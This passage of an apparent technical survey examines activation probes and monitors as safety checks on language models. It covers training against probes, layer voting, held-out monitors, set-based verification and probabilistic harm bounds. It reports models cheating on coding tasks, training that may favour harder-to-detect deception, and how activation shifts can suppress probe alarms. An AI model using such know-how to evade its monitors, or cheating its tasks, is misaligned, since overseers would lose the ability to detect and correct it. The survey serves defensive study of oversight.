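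*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this more directly by training models to move their activations inside a boundary, defined by either a single probe or a polytope with 16 faces. When the boundary stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

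When the researchers kept refitting the boundary as the model changed, behaviour improved. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.75 with a linear polytope. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUC of at least 0.98 and harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original values. Training on activations therefore doesn't have to destroy the information that a later audit needs.

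The improvement wasn't always what an operator would want. After training against harmfulness, the selected models explicitly refused no more than 1% of harmful prompts. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other replies were broken text. The boundary penalised harmful activations but didn't specify a good answer. The models also resisted several standard attacks better, but none of those attacks was adapted to the new training.

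Rewards based on probes have the same narrow focus. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), training with probe scores and choosing the best of 32 samples together reduced hallucinations by 58%. The paper notes that the training of such probes does not encourage them to learn other concepts that matter in a reply, so an operator needs separate measures for those.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes training against a monitor as a trade-off when the model may be deceiving its developers. Training might correct the model's motives, or it might favour deception that is harder to detect, but leaving known deception in place is also risky. An operator who does train on a region should use a different measure to test the result.

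### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained probe | For a linear probe, no shift shorter than r changes the decision on examples that meet the margin | Real changes to the activation are shorter than r |
| Vote across several layers | One layer's mistake doesn't decide the outcome | The layers don't all make the same mistakes |
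| Held-out detector | No formal guarantee, but separate evidence about the trained model | Training didn't also weaken this detector |
| Set-based verification | Every state in a given set passes | The set contains the true state, and the calculation covers every possible error |
| Probabilistic output bound | A limit on the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | The test for harm is correct, and the sampling settings stay the same |

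Adversarial training changes each training example in the way that most increases the probe's error. With a linear probe, there is no need to search for that change, because the worst shift of length r always lowers the score by r‖w‖. In the earlier example, a shift of 5 lowers it by 25, the entire score. Training can therefore require every forbidden example to score above r‖w‖. No shift of length r or less can bring the score of an example that meets this requirement down to zero, but new examples may not meet it.

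People change words rather than activations, so an operator may prefer a guarantee about text. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius of d to mean that a classifier gives the same answer for every text that differs from the original in at most d words. A radius of three covers any three word substitutions, but not a completely rewritten request.

Training on examples of the expected changes helps less reliably. When David and colleagues trained their probe on text with typos, the loss in detection fell from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activation there helped more, reducing the loss to 0.6 points.

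### Several readings

An operator can also combine readings from different layers or tokens. Chen and colleagues do this to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents that a model reads. One version checks each layer separately and raises an alarm if enough of the readings indicate such instructions.

Suppose an input is flagged when at least four of seven layers flag it, and each layer wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs. The combined false-alarm rate is about 0.3% if the layers' mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all make the same mistakes. The researchers' formula for the maximum false-alarm rate gives 4.5% here, but it also assumes independence, an assumption Chen and colleagues call optimistic. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so some shared mistakes are likely.

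They also prove a minimum length for a shift that causes a false alarm. If an alarm needs votes from four layers, the shift must be at least as long as the fourth-shortest distance from a layer's activation to its boundary. The proof treats the shift as a vector added to each layer's activation, but a real change in one layer also alters later layers.

The number of votes required also affects how hard it is to hide a forbidden activation. If all seven layers flag it and the system needs four votes, a shift has to change four decisions to prevent the alarm. If the system needs six votes, changing two is enough. Requiring more agreement reduces false alarms but makes the alarm easier to prevent.

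Combining readings from several tokens works best when the disturbance affects only a few of them. In David and colleagues' tests, probes that combined tokens lost less than one percentage point when the errors were near the end of the message, but about 4 to 17 points when every second word had a typo.

### Detectors kept out of training

A held-out detector is one that the operator never uses to train the model. If training only taught the model to keep its feature activations inside the permitted region, without removing the forbidden thinking, the held-out detector may still detect that thinking.

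*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* tests that assumption on Qwen3-8B, using coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Training penalised whatever one monitor, either a probe or another language model, flagged as suspicious, while the researchers tracked how well the other monitors performed. Training against a probe also made the language-model monitors worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work. Training against a weak language-model monitor also made the probes worse, but training against a strong one seemed to improve most of the other monitors.

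In one run, a strong held-out monitor's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because it had started to rate honest code as more suspicious. In other cases, cheating received lower scores than before but was still distinguishable from honest work, so a new threshold would have restored detection. The study covers one small model and one kind of task, with wide error bars. Its probes read the finished text through a frozen copy of the original model, so it doesn't show how much worse a probe on the trained model's own activations might become.

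Checking a held-out detector a few times during training could reveal such a decline early. But if the operator keeps adjusting the training until the detector's results look good, the detector becomes another training target.

Fitting a new probe after training can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes two probes that were perfect on held-out examples where the model complied with its instructions. On another set of trials, one scored an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. In the compliant examples, the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so the labels couldn't show which one a probe had learned. An operator needs test cases where the two answers differ before concluding that a model has lost, or kept, a representation of the truth.

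Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report for which they interviewed 25 experts. They call methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight weaken.

### Verifying a whole set of states

An operator could test every activation in a given set around one activation, instead of testing only that one. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated drone carrying a hanging load through a gate. The drone's sensors are imprecise, so its true state could be anywhere in a small set around the measured one.

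They describe the set by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, each of which the state can include in any amount from −1 to 1. If a state z passes when w·z + b is at least zero, the lowest value in the set is

w·c + b − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …)

Suppose the centre's value is 0.5, w = (1, 2), g₁ = (0.3, 0) and g₂ = (0, 0.2). The lowest value is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2. The centre passes, but the set fails because it includes unsafe states.

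The drone's safety system reads a compressed version of its state, so the researchers pass the whole set through the encoder and enlarge it wherever the calculation is approximate. With this check, the drone passed safely through the gate in all five scenarios. It did so in one scenario when the system checked only the centre, and in two when the system subtracted the same margin everywhere. In 4.1% of 3,324 evaluations, the centre passed the check while the whole set failed. One safety limit needed a margin about 12 times as large as another, which explains why a single margin did poorly.

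The check guarantees only that every point in the set satisfies the learned safety measure. The guarantee extends to the physical drone only if the error in the learned model of its motion is small enough. Wu and colleagues found that the error was too large for all three safety limits, so they have better results in simulation but no formal guarantee of safe flight.

Applying this to a language model would be harder. The operator would need a set that contains the activations from every relevant rewording of a request, and such sets tend to grow as they are calculated through more layers. If the set becomes too large, it will include unsafe activations for almost any text, and the system will block nearly everything. A check on latents alone also can't cover what a lossy encoder leaves out.

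### Bounding the chance of a harmful reply

An operator can also test the whole system by its outputs. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They assume a test that correctly labels each reply as harmful or harmless.

The standard upper bound comes from sampling. If n independent replies are all harmless, then with 95% confidence the chance of a harmful one is at most

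1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 1,000 replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.37%. At that rate, the model would give about 74 harmful replies if it answered the same prompt 20,000 times. The method gives a correct bound 95% of the time, so some of its bounds will be wrong.

Nazeri and colleagues add a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply that doesn't depend on a confidence level. They search for possible harmful replies and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. If they find two with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the total chance of a harmful reply is at least 0.0004. They use directions in activation space to guide the search, but a poor direction can only make the bound less informative, not wrong.

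On one dangerous question to Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and put the chance of one between zero and 5.2%. The search used the same number of generated tokens and showed that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million. The test for harm checked only for certain words, so this is strictly a lower bound on the chance that those words appear.

A lower bound can prove only that a system isn't perfectly safe. For evidence of safety, even when the lower bound is zero, the operator needs the upper bound, measured with the permitted region switched on. Nazeri and colleagues bound single prompts and leave distributions of prompts for future work, so a bound for one customer's email doesn't apply to the next.
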